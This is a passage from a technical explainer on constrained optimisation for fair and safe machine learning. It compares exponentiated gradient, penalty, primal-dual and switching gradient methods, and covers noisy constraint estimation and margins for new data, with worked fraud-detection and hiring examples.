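1. Compute the prices from scores θ_k, which start at zero: λ_k = B exp(θ_k)/(1 + Σ exp(θ_j)). With four constraints, each price starts at B/5. The 1 in the denominator lets all the prices fall towards zero when no limit binds.
2. Train the classifier h_t that minimises the Lagrangian at these prices.
3. Form the mixture Q̂ of all classifiers so far, with equal probabilities, and the average λ̂ of all prices so far.
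4. Stop and return Q̂ and λ̂ if they pass the test described below.
5. Add η times the excess of h_t over limit k to the score θ_k. The excess is negative if h_t is within the limit.

Adding to a score multiplies its exponential, which is why this rule is called exponentiated gradient. A constraint that the classifiers keep violating soon takes up most of the budget B.

Step 2 is ordinary training with reweighted examples. Suppose two groups of equal size apply for jobs, and the model selects too many people from group A. Let the net multiplier be 0.1 on A's selection rate and −0.1 on B's. Selecting someone from A then adds the equivalent of 0.2 errors to the training objective, and selecting someone from B subtracts the same amount. This is equivalent to giving unqualified applicants from A and qualified applicants from B a weight of 1.2, and everyone else a weight of 0.8. Any learning algorithm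 that accepts weighted examples can do this, whether it trains decision trees or neural networks.

The test in step 4 checks whether Q̂ and λ̂ form a ν-approximate saddle point, meaning that neither player could gain more than ν by changing its choice alone. The algorithm finds the classifier player's best reply to λ̂ by training one more classifier. The multiplier player's best reply is to set every multiplier to zero if Q̂ meets all the limits, and otherwise to set the multiplier for the most violated limit to its maximum, B, and the rest to zero.

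Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues bounds the larger of the two gains after t rounds by

ν_t ≤ B log(m + 1)/(ηt) + ηρ²B,

where m is the number of constraints and ρ is the most by which any single classifier can miss a limit. With η = ν/(2ρ²B), the algorithm therefore stops within 4ρ²B² log(m + 1)/ν² rounds. For demographic parity, ρ is at most 2. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, this is about 26 million rounds, each with at least one training run. That is a worst case, and the algorithm stops earlier if the test succeeds. The number of constraints matters little. A hundred groups instead of two would only about triple the bound.

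### Why the violation depends on B

On the training data, the returned mixture has an error at most 2ν above that of the best permitted mixture, and it exceeds no limit by more than (1 + 2ν)/B. Both bounds come from comparing Q̂ with a permitted mixture Q. Because the classifier player can gain at most ν, the Lagrangian at (Q̂, λ̂) is at most err(Q) + ν. Because the multiplier player can also gain at most ν, it is at least err(Q̂) + B × (largest violation) − ν. Together,

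B × (largest violation) ≤ err(Q) − err(Q̂) + 2ν.

Dropping the violation term gives the bound on the error. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side is at most 1 + 2ν, and dividing by B gives the bound on the violation.

The 1 in that numerator doesn't shrink with longer training. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the violation bound is 0.102, or about ten percentage points, which is too loose to guarantee a five-point parity limit. Raising B to 100 lowers the bound to about one point but multiplies the maximum number of rounds by 100.

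This bound is weak because it allows for a mixture that gains a full unit of accuracy by breaking a limit. On a finite training set, the problem is a linear program, so optimal Lagrange multipliers exist whenever some mixture meets the limits. If their sum λ* is below B, then err(Q) − err(Q̂) for the best permitted Q is at most λ* times the largest violation, and the inequality above limits that violation to 2ν/(B − λ*). For λ* = 2.5, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the limit is 0.0027 instead of 0.102. An engineer who can show that B is above λ* therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds, compared with 1/ε⁴ under the published bound, where B is near 1/ε.

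The full theorem adds terms for sampling error because the goal is to limit the violation among future applicants. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, with logistic regression and boosted decision trees as the base learners. On held-out data, it generally matched or beat the three methods they compared it with.

Users who object to random decisions can instead train a classifier at each point on a grid of Lagrange multipliers and keep the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. With two groups and demographic parity, the grid has one dimension. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, and Agarwal and colleagues consider searching grids of that size too computationally demanding.

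### More than two classes

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness in Binary and Multi-class* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the algorithm to decisions with several possible outcomes. Demographic parity then requires every group to have the same probability of receiving each outcome. With two groups and five outcomes, this gives 20 constraints. The extension can also impose demographic parity and equalized odds together.

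Their theorem has the same form as before. After T rounds, the mixture is an approximate saddle point with an error of order B√(log(m + 1))/√T plus τ, where τ is how far each trained classifier may fall short of the best reply. Increasing the number of constraints, m, from 4 to 20 roughly doubles the required number of rounds.

In each round, the algorithm gives every example one target outcome and one weight, then trains a classifier to match the targets. With three or more outcomes, this training treats all wrong outcomes as equally bad, although the multipliers may make one of them almost as good as the target. Even a perfect learner could therefore miss the best response, and more rounds would not reduce this error, τ.

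In tests on seven multi-class datasets, with logistic regression as the base learner, all three versions of the method reduced unfairness on every dataset and metric. Macro F1, a measure of predictive quality averaged over classes, stayed close to the baseline except on the two datasets with the most classes, where it fell slightly. In tests on the two-class Adult income data, the original algorithm with a demographic parity constraint made the classifier worse on two other fairness measures, which the constraint does not control.

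### Penalties with a fixed weight

A penalty method fixes the weight on the constraint in advance. In the simplest form, the weighted sum f(w) + μg(w), the weight μ has to equal the unknown multiplier λ* exactly. Even the exact value, μ = 2.5, doesn't help with the bank's mixtures, because it gives every mixture of detectors A and B the same score.

Penalising only the excess, with f(w) + ρ max(0, g(w)), gives the same minimisers as the constrained problem for any ρ above λ*. A subgradient method on this sum guarantees a gap of at most DG(1 + ρ)/√T, and a violation of at most that amount divided by ρ − λ*. With ρ = B, both bounds are slightly better than those for the capped primal-dual method. Adjusting the multiplier, as the primal-dual method does, therefore does not improve the worst-case bounds for functions with kinks, and both methods need an upper bound on λ*.

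In practice, people often choose the weight by preference. *FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses as its criterion the classification loss plus α times a sum of absolute gaps between groups, with α set by "how much we care" about fairness violations. This sum is zero only at exact parity, so it penalizes any excess over a limit of zero. In a convex problem, an α above some threshold would remove the gaps entirely, and a smaller one might leave some of them. The threshold depends on the data and the model, so caring strongly about fairness doesn't ensure that α is above it.

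### Quadratic penalties

A quadratic penalty, f(w) + (ρ/2) max(0, g(w))², has no kink at the limit if g is smooth. It also has no slope there, so a small violation costs almost nothing, and the minimiser stays outside the limit whenever the limit binds. Let v be its violation. The penalty pulls on w as strongly as a fixed price of ρv would, so the minimiser also minimises f(w) + ρv g(w). Comparing it with w* gives f(w) + ρv² ≤ f*. Since f(w) is at least f* − λ*v,

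v ≤ λ*/ρ.

The violation therefore falls in inverse proportion to the weight. In the example with λ* = 2, it is exactly 2/(2 + ρ), so a violation of 0.01 requires ρ = 198. At that weight, the penalized objective curves a hundred times as sharply outside the limit as inside, so gradient descent with a fixed step size needs steps one hundredth the size it could use on the loss alone. On smooth problems, an accelerated gradient method needs on the order of √(ρ/ε) iterations, or 1/ε when ρ is near 1/ε.

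An augmented Lagrangian combines a Lagrange multiplier with a quadratic penalty. After each minimisation, it adds ρ times the constraint value to the multiplier. In the example with ρ = 18 and a starting multiplier of zero, the first three minimisations leave violations of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the updates raise the multiplier to 1.8, 1.98 and 1.998. A pure quadratic penalty would need ρ = 1,998 to reduce the violation to 0.001.

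### How the rates compare

Primal-dual methods have a clear advantage when f and g are smooth. The Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier is then smooth too, whereas the penalised sum f(w) + B max(0, g(w)) still has a kink where g(w) = 0. Primal-dual methods can therefore use the faster techniques for smooth functions.

Yu and Neely's method takes on the order of 1/ε steps to reach a tolerance of ε, using only gradients and a projection onto a simple set. It replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a "virtual queue", a running total Q of the constraint values that never falls below zero. After t steps, Q is at least the sum of the constraint values so far, so the averaged model exceeds the limit by at most Q/t. If the queue stays bounded, the violation shrinks like 1/t.

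Zhang and Lan's method, which replaces the constraints with linear approximations at each step, is faster still. Its guarantee for both the gap and r times the violation is

2LD²/(N(N + 1))

after N gradient evaluations, where L bounds the smoothness constant of the Lagrangian for prices up to r above λ*. For f(w) = (w − 2)² and g(w) = w² − 1, starting at w = 0, λ* is 1 and L is 6 when r = 1. To match the tolerance of 0.0404 that the smooth bound for switching gives after 10,000 steps, this method needs 17 evaluations. Each one comes with a quadratic program to solve, although that is cheap with one constraint.

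The step sizes of the basic method depend on λ*, but the August 2026 version of the paper adds variants that adjust their step sizes automatically when w stays in a bounded region. These variants need no problem constants, except that the user must know the strong convexity constant if the loss is strongly convex. For a strongly convex loss, the version of the method without quadratic programs needs on the order of 1/√ε matrix-vector multiplications instead of 1/ε.

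The table omits constants and, except in the mixtures row, gives the number of steps or gradient evaluations. Every method in the table except switching assumes that an optimal multiplier exists.

| Problem | Method | Cost | Main conditions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex with kinks | Switching | 1/ε² | exact values of g | average of nearly feasible iterates |
| Convex with kinks | Capped primal-dual | 1/ε² | B above λ*, bounded region | average of all iterates |
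| Convex with kinks | Penalty on the excess | 1/ε² | weight above λ* | average of all iterates |
| Convex with kinks | Metel and Takeda | 1/ε² | Slater point exists | weighted average |
| Mixtures of classifiers | Agarwal and colleagues | 1/ε⁴ training runs, or 1/ε² if B is above λ* | exact best replies | random mixture |
| Kinks, strongly convex loss | Boob and Khalafi | 1/ε | bounded region | last iterate |
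| Kinks, strongly convex loss and constraint | Switching | 1/ε | known curvature | weighted average |
| Smooth | Switching | 1/ε² | exact values of g | average of nearly feasible iterates |
| Smooth | Yu and Neely | 1/ε | bounded region | average of all iterates |
| Smooth | Zhang and Lan | 1/√ε | a quadratic program per step | weighted average |
| Smooth, strongly convex loss | Zhang and Lan | log(1/ε) | a quadratic program per step | weighted average |

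### When to use which

Switching is a strong choice for a single nonsmooth constraint. It has no multiplier, cap or penalty weight to set, and its guarantee covers exact parity, where no Slater point exists. Each step needs a subgradient of only one function. Every iterate in the average is within the tolerance, whereas primal-dual averages can include iterates far outside the limit, as in the circling example.

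Primal-dual methods have an advantage when there are many constraints. An algorithm that switches on the largest violation has to evaluate every constraint at every step. Xu's method, which uses an augmented Lagrangian, samples one constraint per step and updates only that constraint's multiplier. This matters when a limit has to hold under many possible conditions and the engineer turns each sampled condition into a constraint. According to a rule Xu quotes, a model with 30 parameters needs about 300,000 sampled conditions for 99% confidence that it meets the limit under at least 99% of conditions.

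Xu's method takes on the order of 1/ε² steps in general. If the loss is strongly convex, it takes on the order of 1/ε steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The switching method achieves this faster rate only if the constraints are also strongly convex.

A primal-dual run also produces an estimate of λ*, though the average multiplier over the run is more reliable than the last one. This estimate is most useful when there are several limits, because it shows which of them reduce accuracy the most. In a switching method, the share of steps taken on the constraints gives similar information. *Some Primal-Dual Theory for Subgradient Methods for Strongly Convex Optimization* (2023) describes a related method whose implicit multipliers come from the total weight of the steps on each constraint. *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* also computes multipliers as a by-product, and uses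 a Slater point to bound the gap between f* and the resulting lower bound on the loss.

The multiplier applies only near the current limit. The bank's λ* of 2.5 holds for limits from 4% to 8%. Above 8%, detector A alone is the best choice and a looser limit gains nothing. Below 4%, the bank has to mix detector B with one that blocks no payments, and tightening the limit by one percentage point lets through 20 more points of fraud.

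## What changes when the constraint can only be measured with noise?

The proof for the switching gradient method requires the exact value of g at every step. With a large or growing dataset, the algorithm usually has only an estimate from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. Suppose the bank's limit is 5%, its tolerance is one percentage point, and the current detector blocks 8% of honest payments. An exact measurement would trigger a constraint step, but a random sample of 100 honest payments contains six or fewer blocked ones about 30% of the time. In those cases, the algorithm takes a loss step from a model that exceeds the limit by more than the tolerance, and it includes that model in the average it returns.

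Noise in the gradients does less harm than noise in the constraint value g, because gradient errors with a mean of zero tend to cancel over many steps. Errors in g need not cancel, because the method uses g to choose between a loss step and a constraint step and never takes a mix of the two. Islamov and colleagues remark that their proof becomes much simpler if g is exact and only the subgradients are noisy.

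In effect, noise turns hard switching into soft switching. The probability of a constraint step rises gradually as g passes the threshold, so on average the model follows a blend of the two gradients and settles where they balance. For example, suppose the loss is f(w) = (w − 2)², the constraint function is g(w) = w − 1, the threshold is 0.1, and measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. With small steps, the iterates settle around g = 0.164, where 63% of the steps are constraint steps. If we divide the loss by ten, the gradients balance with only 18% constraint steps, and the iterates settle around g = −0.084, needlessly far inside the limit. Taking more steps doesn't correct either error. Noise roughly causes extra violation when the multiplier is above 1 and an unnecessary margin when it is below 1.

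### Three guarantees for a random output

An algorithm that samples its data returns a different model each time it runs. A theorem about its output can therefore guarantee that the violation is small on average over runs, in most runs, or in every run.

A small expected violation is the weakest of these guarantees. Suppose the bank's detector meets the limit in 99 runs out of 100 but blocks 45% of honest payments in the other run, a violation of 0.40. The expected violation is then only 0.004, which is within a tolerance of 0.01, but a bank that trains its detector once may still get the bad one. A bound on the expected value of g is even weaker, because it lets good runs offset bad ones. Islamov and colleagues prove a bound of this second kind for randomly compressed messages.

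A high-probability guarantee bounds both the gap and the violation by ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It still permits the bad run above if δ = 0.01, but not if δ = 0.001. Markov's inequality gives such a guarantee from a bound on the expected violation, but ensuring a violation of at most 0.01 in 99% of runs then requires an expected violation of at most 0.0001. If the number of steps grows like 1/ε², that takes 10,000 times as many steps as an expected violation of 0.01. Direct proofs usually give much better guarantees, because their bounds grow only with a power of log(1/δ).

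Lu and Xiao (2025), in *First-order methods for stochastic and finite-sum convex optimization with deterministic constraints*, argue that many applications, such as energy systems and transport, need more than a small expected violation. They define two kinds of solution:

- An ε-expectedly feasible stochastic optimal solution has an expected violation of at most ε.
- An ε-surely feasible stochastic optimal solution has a violation of at most ε in every run.

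Both definitions require the loss to be within ε of f* only in expectation, so an unlucky run may return a fraud detector with a high loss. Under the second definition, however, it can't return one that blocks far too many honest payments.

### Certainty about the limit when only the loss is noisy

A method that uses random samples can guarantee the limit in every run if it samples only the loss. Lu and Xiao assume that the algorithm can compute g and its gradient exactly. Each step combines a sampled gradient of the loss with the exact gradient of a quadratic penalty, (ρ/2) max(0, g(w))², whose weight ρ grows with the step number t as (t + 4)^(3/2).

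Even if every sample is as misleading as possible, the penalised objective ends within some amount M of its minimum, and M stays bounded however long the run is, because the sampled gradients have bounded length and w stays in a bounded region. A violation v adds ρv²/2 to the objective, so v can't be much larger than √(2M/ρ). As ρ grows, misleading samples can still raise the loss, but the largest violation they can cause shrinks.

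After T steps, the violation is of order T^(−3/4) in every run, and the expected gap is of order T^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. A version with a fixed weight of T^(3/2) removes that factor. If all the problem's constants are 1, its bounds after 10,000 steps are 0.003 for the violation and 0.09 for the expected gap. The number of steps needed to bring both within ε is of order 1/ε², the same as without a constraint. Lu and Xiao tried both versions on a logistic regression with 100 features and 50 constraints. The version with a growing weight reduced the loss much faster, while the fixed-weight version reduced the violation slightly faster.

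For a finite dataset of s examples, the algorithm reduces the noise in the loss gradient. It periodically computes the full gradient at a reference model and uses it to correct the sampled gradients, which become more accurate as the current model approaches the reference. A surely feasible solution then takes on the order of s log s + √s/ε^(3/2) gradient evaluations, and an expectedly feasible one takes on the order of s log s + √s/ε. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.001, that is roughly 3.3 million evaluations for the surely feasible solution and 0.2 million for the expectedly feasible one, ignoring constants. An optimal method that uses the full gradient at every step needs on the order of s/ε evaluations, or 10 million, but its output is deterministic.

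Guaranteeing a bound on the violation takes more steps than bounding it in expectation, because it requires a larger penalty weight ρ. The guaranteed bound falls like 1/√ρ, whereas the expected violation falls like 1/ρ. The bound on the gap grows in proportion to ρ, so a larger weight requires more steps to offset it.

The theorems also assume convex, smooth constraints, a loss that is smooth apart from a simple term, and the existence of an optimal multiplier. The requirement for exact values of g is the hardest to meet in practice. In Lu and Xiao's experiments, the constraints require the model to classify 50 particular examples correctly, which takes little compute to check. The bank can also compute a smooth stand-in for its blocking rate exactly on a fixed dataset, though the resulting certainty wouldn't extend to future customers. This would take a pass over all the honest payments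 at every step, which the counts above don't include.

### Reusing earlier measurements

Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) analyse switching when g itself is noisy. In each communication round, the server asks m randomly chosen clients to measure the constraint on B examples each. The noise in the combined estimate has variance

V = σ_c²/m + σ_d²/(mB),

where σ_c measures how much the clients differ and σ_d measures the noise from a single example. Suppose the bank's data sit in separate branches, and six of them take part in each round with 100 payments each. If σ_c = 0.02 and σ_d = 0.2, then √V is about 0.012. Even if each branch measured its own rate perfectly, √V would still be 0.008, because the six branches may not be typical.

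The simplest approach, direct switching, uses a fresh estimate in every round. Let Γ be a bound on the estimation error that holds in all rounds, and let R be the tolerance the algorithm could reach with exact values of g. The switching threshold is R + Γ. Whenever the algorithm takes a constraint step, the true value of g is above R, so the noise-free argument still shows that the mean gap over the loss steps is at most R. Whenever it takes a loss step, the true value of g is at most R + 2Γ. The guarantee for the loss is therefore unchanged, but the violation may be up to 2Γ larger.

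More rounds reduce R but slightly increase Γ = √(2V log(2K/δ)), because each round is another chance for a large error. With K = 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the branches' Γ is about 0.062. The theorem then allows an extra violation of more than 12 percentage points, which makes it useless for a 5% limit.

A running average, also called momentum, can reduce the noise. It keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old estimate and adds a fraction α of the new measurement. With α = 0.01, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 7% of its original value. But the average includes measurements of earlier models, so it lags behind the current one. If α = 0.1 and the true blocking rate falls by 0.1 percentage points per round, the running average ends up 0.9 points too high. Limiting this lag requires small steps, which slow down training. Upadhyay and colleagues balance the two effects with α = K^(−1/2)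 and a step size of order K^(−3/4). The gap and the violation then both fall like K^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

STORM, an existing technique for estimating gradients, adjusts the old estimate for the change in the model before averaging in a new measurement. Suppose the old estimate of the blocking rate is 6%. On a new sample of 100 payments, the previous model blocks nine and the current model blocks eight. Either rate alone could easily be off by two or three percentage points, but the one-point difference is more reliable because both models were tested on the same payments. STORM therefore lowers the old estimate to 5% before averaging it with the new measurement of 8%. With a weight of α = 0.1 on the new measurement, the result is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 8% = 5.3%, whereas a plain running average gives 6.2%.

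With less lag, the model can take larger steps, of order K^(−2/3), and the tolerance improves to K^(−1/3). STORM needs two constraint evaluations per example instead of one, and the noise in their difference must shrink in proportion to the distance between the two models. A smooth stand-in for the blocking rate can satisfy this, but a raw count can't, because even a tiny change in the model may flip a payment from allowed to blocked.

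The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Estimate of g | Tolerance after K rounds | Rounds for ε = 0.1 | Rounds for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | K^(−1/2) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Fresh small sample | K^(−1/2) plus a lasting error in the violation | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Running average | K^(−1/4) | 10,000 | 100 million |
| STORM | K^(−1/3) | 1,000 | 1 million |

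The proofs also require the server to choose one group of clients to measure the constraint and then, independently, another to compute the gradients. If the same branches did both, loss steps would tend to happen when the chosen branches had unusually low blocking rates, so the loss gradients would over-represent those branches.

### Tests on tumours and incomes

Upadhyay and colleagues again used the breast cancer data for Neyman–Pearson classification. They trained on 80% of the 569 tumours, divided evenly among 20 clients. Six clients took part in each of 2,500 rounds, and each measured the constraint on a single example, so every direct estimate used six tumours. The limit on the constrained class's loss was 0.05, and they ran each method with three random seeds.

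Direct switching failed to meet the limit within the 2,500 rounds. The running average and STORM both met it and reduced the loss about as fast as a centralised version that had all the data, though with more variation between runs. Larger samples and more clients per round helped direct switching a lot but made much less difference to the other two.

The experiment supports using earlier measurements, but it doesn't test the predicted rates. Upadhyay and colleagues tuned α to 0.35, while the theorem's formulas give 0.02 for the running average and about 0.005 for STORM.

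The fairness experiment used the Adult income data and a neural network with 6,529 parameters. The constraint limited the difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities to 0.05. Ten clients held differently distributed data, and five took part in each of 500 rounds with 128 examples each. The comparison included a penalty method using the best of three weights, and IPP-ConEx, an established centralised method that uses multipliers.

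This time direct switching, the penalty method and IPP-ConEx stayed further inside the limit than necessary and had a higher loss. The running average and STORM met the limit with the lowest loss, close to that of the centralised version with full information.

Upadhyay and colleagues attribute both failures of direct switching to estimation error. The failures went in opposite directions, which would fit the balancing argument above if the multiplier was large for the tumours and small for the incomes, but the researchers don't report multipliers. The absolute value in the parity gap may also contribute. If the true gap is zero, noisy estimates of it can't be negative, so they are too high on average, and a running average doesn't remove that bias. The theorem assumes unbiased estimates and convex functions, so it doesn't cover this experiment.

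Upadhyay and colleagues left STORM out of the third experiment, in which a policy balances a pole on a cart while avoiding prohibited zones. STORM requires an estimate of what the previous policy would have done on the same trajectory. They tried to get this by reweighting the current policy's trajectories, but the results were too unstable to guide the switch. The policy still learned faster with the running average than with direct switching.

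### The dispute over Safe-EF

Safe-EF, the method of Islamov and colleagues for compressed communication, also bases its switching on a fresh estimate in each round. Their theorem for noisy constraints therefore requires on the order of 1/ε² samples per estimate, or 1/ε⁴ over the whole run. When they trained 16 simulated humanoid robots, runs with 256 or 512 samples per estimate failed numerically. Runs with 1,024 samples worked, 2,048 gave better results, and 4,096 did not improve them further. They list the need for large samples as a limitation and suspect that the algorithm itself causes it.

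Upadhyay and colleagues raise two objections, but only the one about negative optimality gaps applies to the theorem for noisy constraints. The other, about random compression, applies only to the theorem for exact constraint values. They accept that it would disappear for deterministic compression, such as sending only the largest entries of each message, and the theorem for noisy constraints already assumes deterministic compression.

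One repair that Upadhyay and colleagues suggest is a lower bound on the negative gaps. The inequality f(w) − f* ≥ −λ*g(w), from the discussion of epsilon-solutions, gives such a bound whenever an optimal multiplier exists. If the disputed step has the form they describe, this seems to be enough. The theorem would keep its rate and its bound on the violation, but it would also have to assume that an optimal multiplier exists, and its bound on the loss would grow from ε to order (1 + λ*)ε. Islamov and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, do not seem to have replied publicly.

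### Noisy constraints on a single machine

The same remedies work when all the data are in one place. *Unified High-Probability Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Estimation* (Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that applies to any estimator of g. If the estimator's error stays below Γ throughout the run, switching has an optimality gap of at most some ε and a violation of at most ε + Γ. With a running average, switching needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples in total. Earlier switching methods needed as many, but they took about 1/ε² of them at every step. STORM lowers the total to order 1/ε³, which Luo and colleagues describe as the first such improvement for constraints that are expectations.

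Several related estimators achieve the same order. SPIDER measures g on a large sample at regular intervals. In between, it updates the estimate by adding the change in g from one model to the next, measured on the same sample for both models. Another variant uses sampled gradients to predict that change, which works if g is smooth. In these results, the term in the tolerance that comes from gradient noise grows in proportion to √log(4/δ), so lowering the failure probability δ from 10% to 1% raises that term by only 27%.

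Switching itself accounts for some of the extra samples. A primal-dual method adds a multiple of the estimated constraint value to the multiplier at each step, so errors with a mean of zero partly cancel, as they do for gradients. If the multiplier is capped at a value above λ*, such a method still needs only on the order of 1/ε² samples, although this guarantee holds in expectation. Choosing the cap requires an upper bound on λ*, which switching does not need.

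### Limits for the worst-off client

The average over clients can meet a limit even when one client far exceeds it. If nine branches block 4% of honest payments and a tenth blocks 14%, the average is 5%. If g is instead the largest of the branches' constraint values, every branch must meet the limit. When the values are exact, switching handles this like any other set of constraints.

A maximum is harder to estimate from a sample than an average is. If six of 20 branches take part in each round, the worst one is absent 70% of the time. The largest value in the sample can't exceed the true maximum, so the estimate is too low on average, and combining many rounds doesn't remove the bias.

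Several of the same researchers address this problem in *First-order softmax weighted switching gradient method* (2026). According to Upadhyay and colleagues, the method targets both the worst client's loss and the worst client's constraint, and it allows only some clients to take part in each round. Softmax weights grow exponentially with a client's value, so the clients with the highest values dominate without the abrupt jumps of a true maximum. Its analysis needs special conditions on how the maximum over a sample behaves. Upadhyay and colleagues believe their own method of tracking g across rounds could reduce the number of samples the softmax method needs.

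## How can an approximate solution be made to meet the requirement?

An epsilon-solution may exceed its limit by ε, so a detector that blocks 5.5% of honest payments can qualify as one and still break the bank's 5% rule. Papers sometimes blur the difference between meeting a limit and meeting it to within ε. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) proves only that the violation is at most ε, although it calls some clients' requirements "nonnegotiable" and describes every safety budget as "strictly respected" under its formulation. The algorithm switches to constraint steps at a stricter threshold, such as ε/2, but this only makes up for the error of the softmax approximation.

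If a convex problem has a Slater point w_s, with g(w_s) = −s, the engineer can remove the remaining violation either by training against a stricter limit or by mixing the trained model with w_s afterwards.

### Training against a stricter limit

Tightening the limit means training with g(w) ≤ −ε instead of g(w) ≤ 0. An epsilon-solution w̄ of the tightened problem exceeds the stricter limit by at most ε, so it satisfies the original limit, g(w̄) ≤ 0.

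The stricter limit may rule out w*, in which case the best achievable loss rises. To bound the rise, move a fraction ε/s of the way from w* to w_s. By convexity, the constraint value at the new point is at most

(1 − ε/s) × 0 + (ε/s) × (−s) = −ε,

so the point meets the stricter limit. Its loss is at most f* + ε(f(w_s) − f*)/s, and the best model under the stricter limit does at least as well. Training adds its own gap of up to ε, so

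f(w̄) − f* ≤ ε + ε(f(w_s) − f*)/s.

If s = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and f(w_s) − f* = 0.2, tightening adds at most 0.01 × 0.2/0.1 = 0.02 to the training gap of 0.01, for a total of at most 0.03.

Tightening the limit by ε often raises the objective by much less than the bound. For small ε, the increase is about λ*ε, and the ratio (f(w_s) − f*)/s is only an upper bound on λ*. If the bank uses the detector that blocks nothing as its Slater point, the bound on the increase in missed fraud is 0.01 × 0.825/0.05 = 0.165, or 16.5 percentage points. Tightening the limit from 5% to 4% actually raises the lowest possible miss rate by 2.5 points, from 17.5% to 20%.

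### Mixing with a Slater point

The alternative is to train against the original limit and then return

(1 − θ)w̄ + θw_s, with θ = ε/(ε + s).

This is the feasible point from the earlier bound on the distance to the feasible set. By convexity, its optimality gap is at most (1 − θ)ε + θ(f(w_s) − f*). With the same numbers, θ is 1/11 and the gap is at most 0.0091 + 0.0182, or about 0.027.

This bound is s/(s + ε) times the one for tightening, so it is always a little lower. But mixing requires w_s itself, while tightening only requires that such a point exists. Mixing also lets the engineer use the violation measured after training, whereas with tightening the engineer has to choose the stricter limit in advance. For example, if w̄ exceeds the limit by only 0.002, then θ = 0.002/0.102, or about 2%, is enough.

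The choice of Slater point affects how much the loss rises when the mixture is brought within the limit. Suppose training gives the bank the half-and-half mixture of detectors A and B, which blocks 6% of honest payments and misses 15% of fraud. Mixing in the detector that blocks nothing, with weight 1/6, lowers the blocking rate to 5% but raises the miss rate to 29.2%. Detector B has a margin of only one percentage point, but mixing it in with weight 1/2 also lowers the blocking rate to 5%, and the miss rate rises only to 17.5%, the lowest the limit permits. A good Slater point has a low ratio of extra loss to margin, (f(w_s) − f*)/s. This ratio is 2.5 for detector B and 16.5 for the detector that blocks nothing.

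If the bank mixes detectors by choosing one at random for each payment, the repair works even if f and g aren't convex. Averaging the detectors' parameters instead requires convexity.

Both repairs become expensive as the margin s shrinks. The table keeps ε = 0.01 and f(w_s) − f* = 0.2.

| Margin s | Total gap with tightening, at most | Total gap with mixing, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
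| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| 0.02 | 0.110 | 0.073 |
| 0.01 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| 0.001 | no guarantee | 0.183 |

In the last row, there may be no model that meets the stricter limit, and the mixture is 91% w_s. A smaller ε helps, but it takes longer to reach. With s = 0.01, keeping the total gap for tightening at 0.03 requires an ε of about 0.0014 instead of 0.01. A method that takes on the order of 1/ε² steps then needs 49 times as many. Under exact parity there is no Slater point, so neither tightening the limit nor mixing in w_s works.

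### A margin for new data

So far, g has been whatever function the algorithm trains on. If that function is an average over a sample, a model with g(w̄) ≤ 0 may still exceed the limit on new data.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds this error. The average of n independent values between 0 and 1 differs from its expectation by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Suppose an employer tests one fixed hiring model on n held-out applicants from each of two groups. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each group gives t = √(ln 80/(2n)), and the gap between the two selection rates can be off by twice that amount. At 95% confidence, the margin is therefore

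m = 2√(ln 80/(2n)).

The margin is about 0.13 with 500 people per group and 0.013 with 50,000. Applying the inequality directly to the difference between the rates gives a smaller margin of √(ln 40/n), where n is the number of people per group. This is 0.086 for 500 people and 0.0086 for 50,000.

With 500 people per group, this method can't certify any model under a five-point parity limit, because the true gap could be 8.6 points even if the measured gap is zero. A model with a measured gap of three points needs a margin of two points, which takes about 9,200 people per group. The usual normal approximation gives a smaller margin than Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst case. If both selection rates are near 40%, that margin is about six points with 500 people per group, which is still above the limit.

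These margins also limit how much a smaller optimisation tolerance helps. On new data, the gap can exceed the limit by up to ε + m. When m is about 0.13, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers that sum only from about 0.142 to 0.133, but may take a hundred times as many steps. A sensible target for ε is around a tenth of m, which is 0.013 for 500 people per group and 0.0013 for 50,000. If DG = 1, the switching method reaches these tolerances in about 5,700 and 570,000 steps. The number of worthwhile steps grows in proportion to the amount of data, because m² shrinks like 1/n.

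To allow for both errors, the employer can tighten the limit by ε + m. With 50,000 people per group and a five-point limit, the employer would train with a limit of about 3.5 points. The loss bound for tightening still applies, with ε + m in place of ε in the term that contains s.

### Guarantees for a model chosen by training

The margin above is valid for a single model that the employer fixed before looking at the test data. Training compares many models on the same sample and favours those that happen to meet the limit on that sample. With a thousand models to choose from, ln 80 would become ln 80,000, and the margin for 500 people per group would grow from 0.13 to 0.21. For infinite families of models, the theorems replace the number of models with a measure of how flexible the family is.

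Agarwal and colleagues add sampling terms to the bounds for the training data so that the bounds hold for the true population with high probability. These terms depend on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. For most families, it shrinks like 1/√n for a sample of n people. The sampling term for the error is of order 1/√n. For demographic parity, each constraint has a term of order 1/√n for the whole sample and another of order 1/√n_a for a group of n_a people. A small group therefore weakens the guarantee even when the whole dataset is large.

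The recommended saddle-point tolerance ν is proportional to 1/√n and the recommended multiplier cap B is proportional to √n, where n is the sample size, so that the optimisation error doesn't dominate the sampling error. With these settings, the bound on the number of training rounds grows like n².

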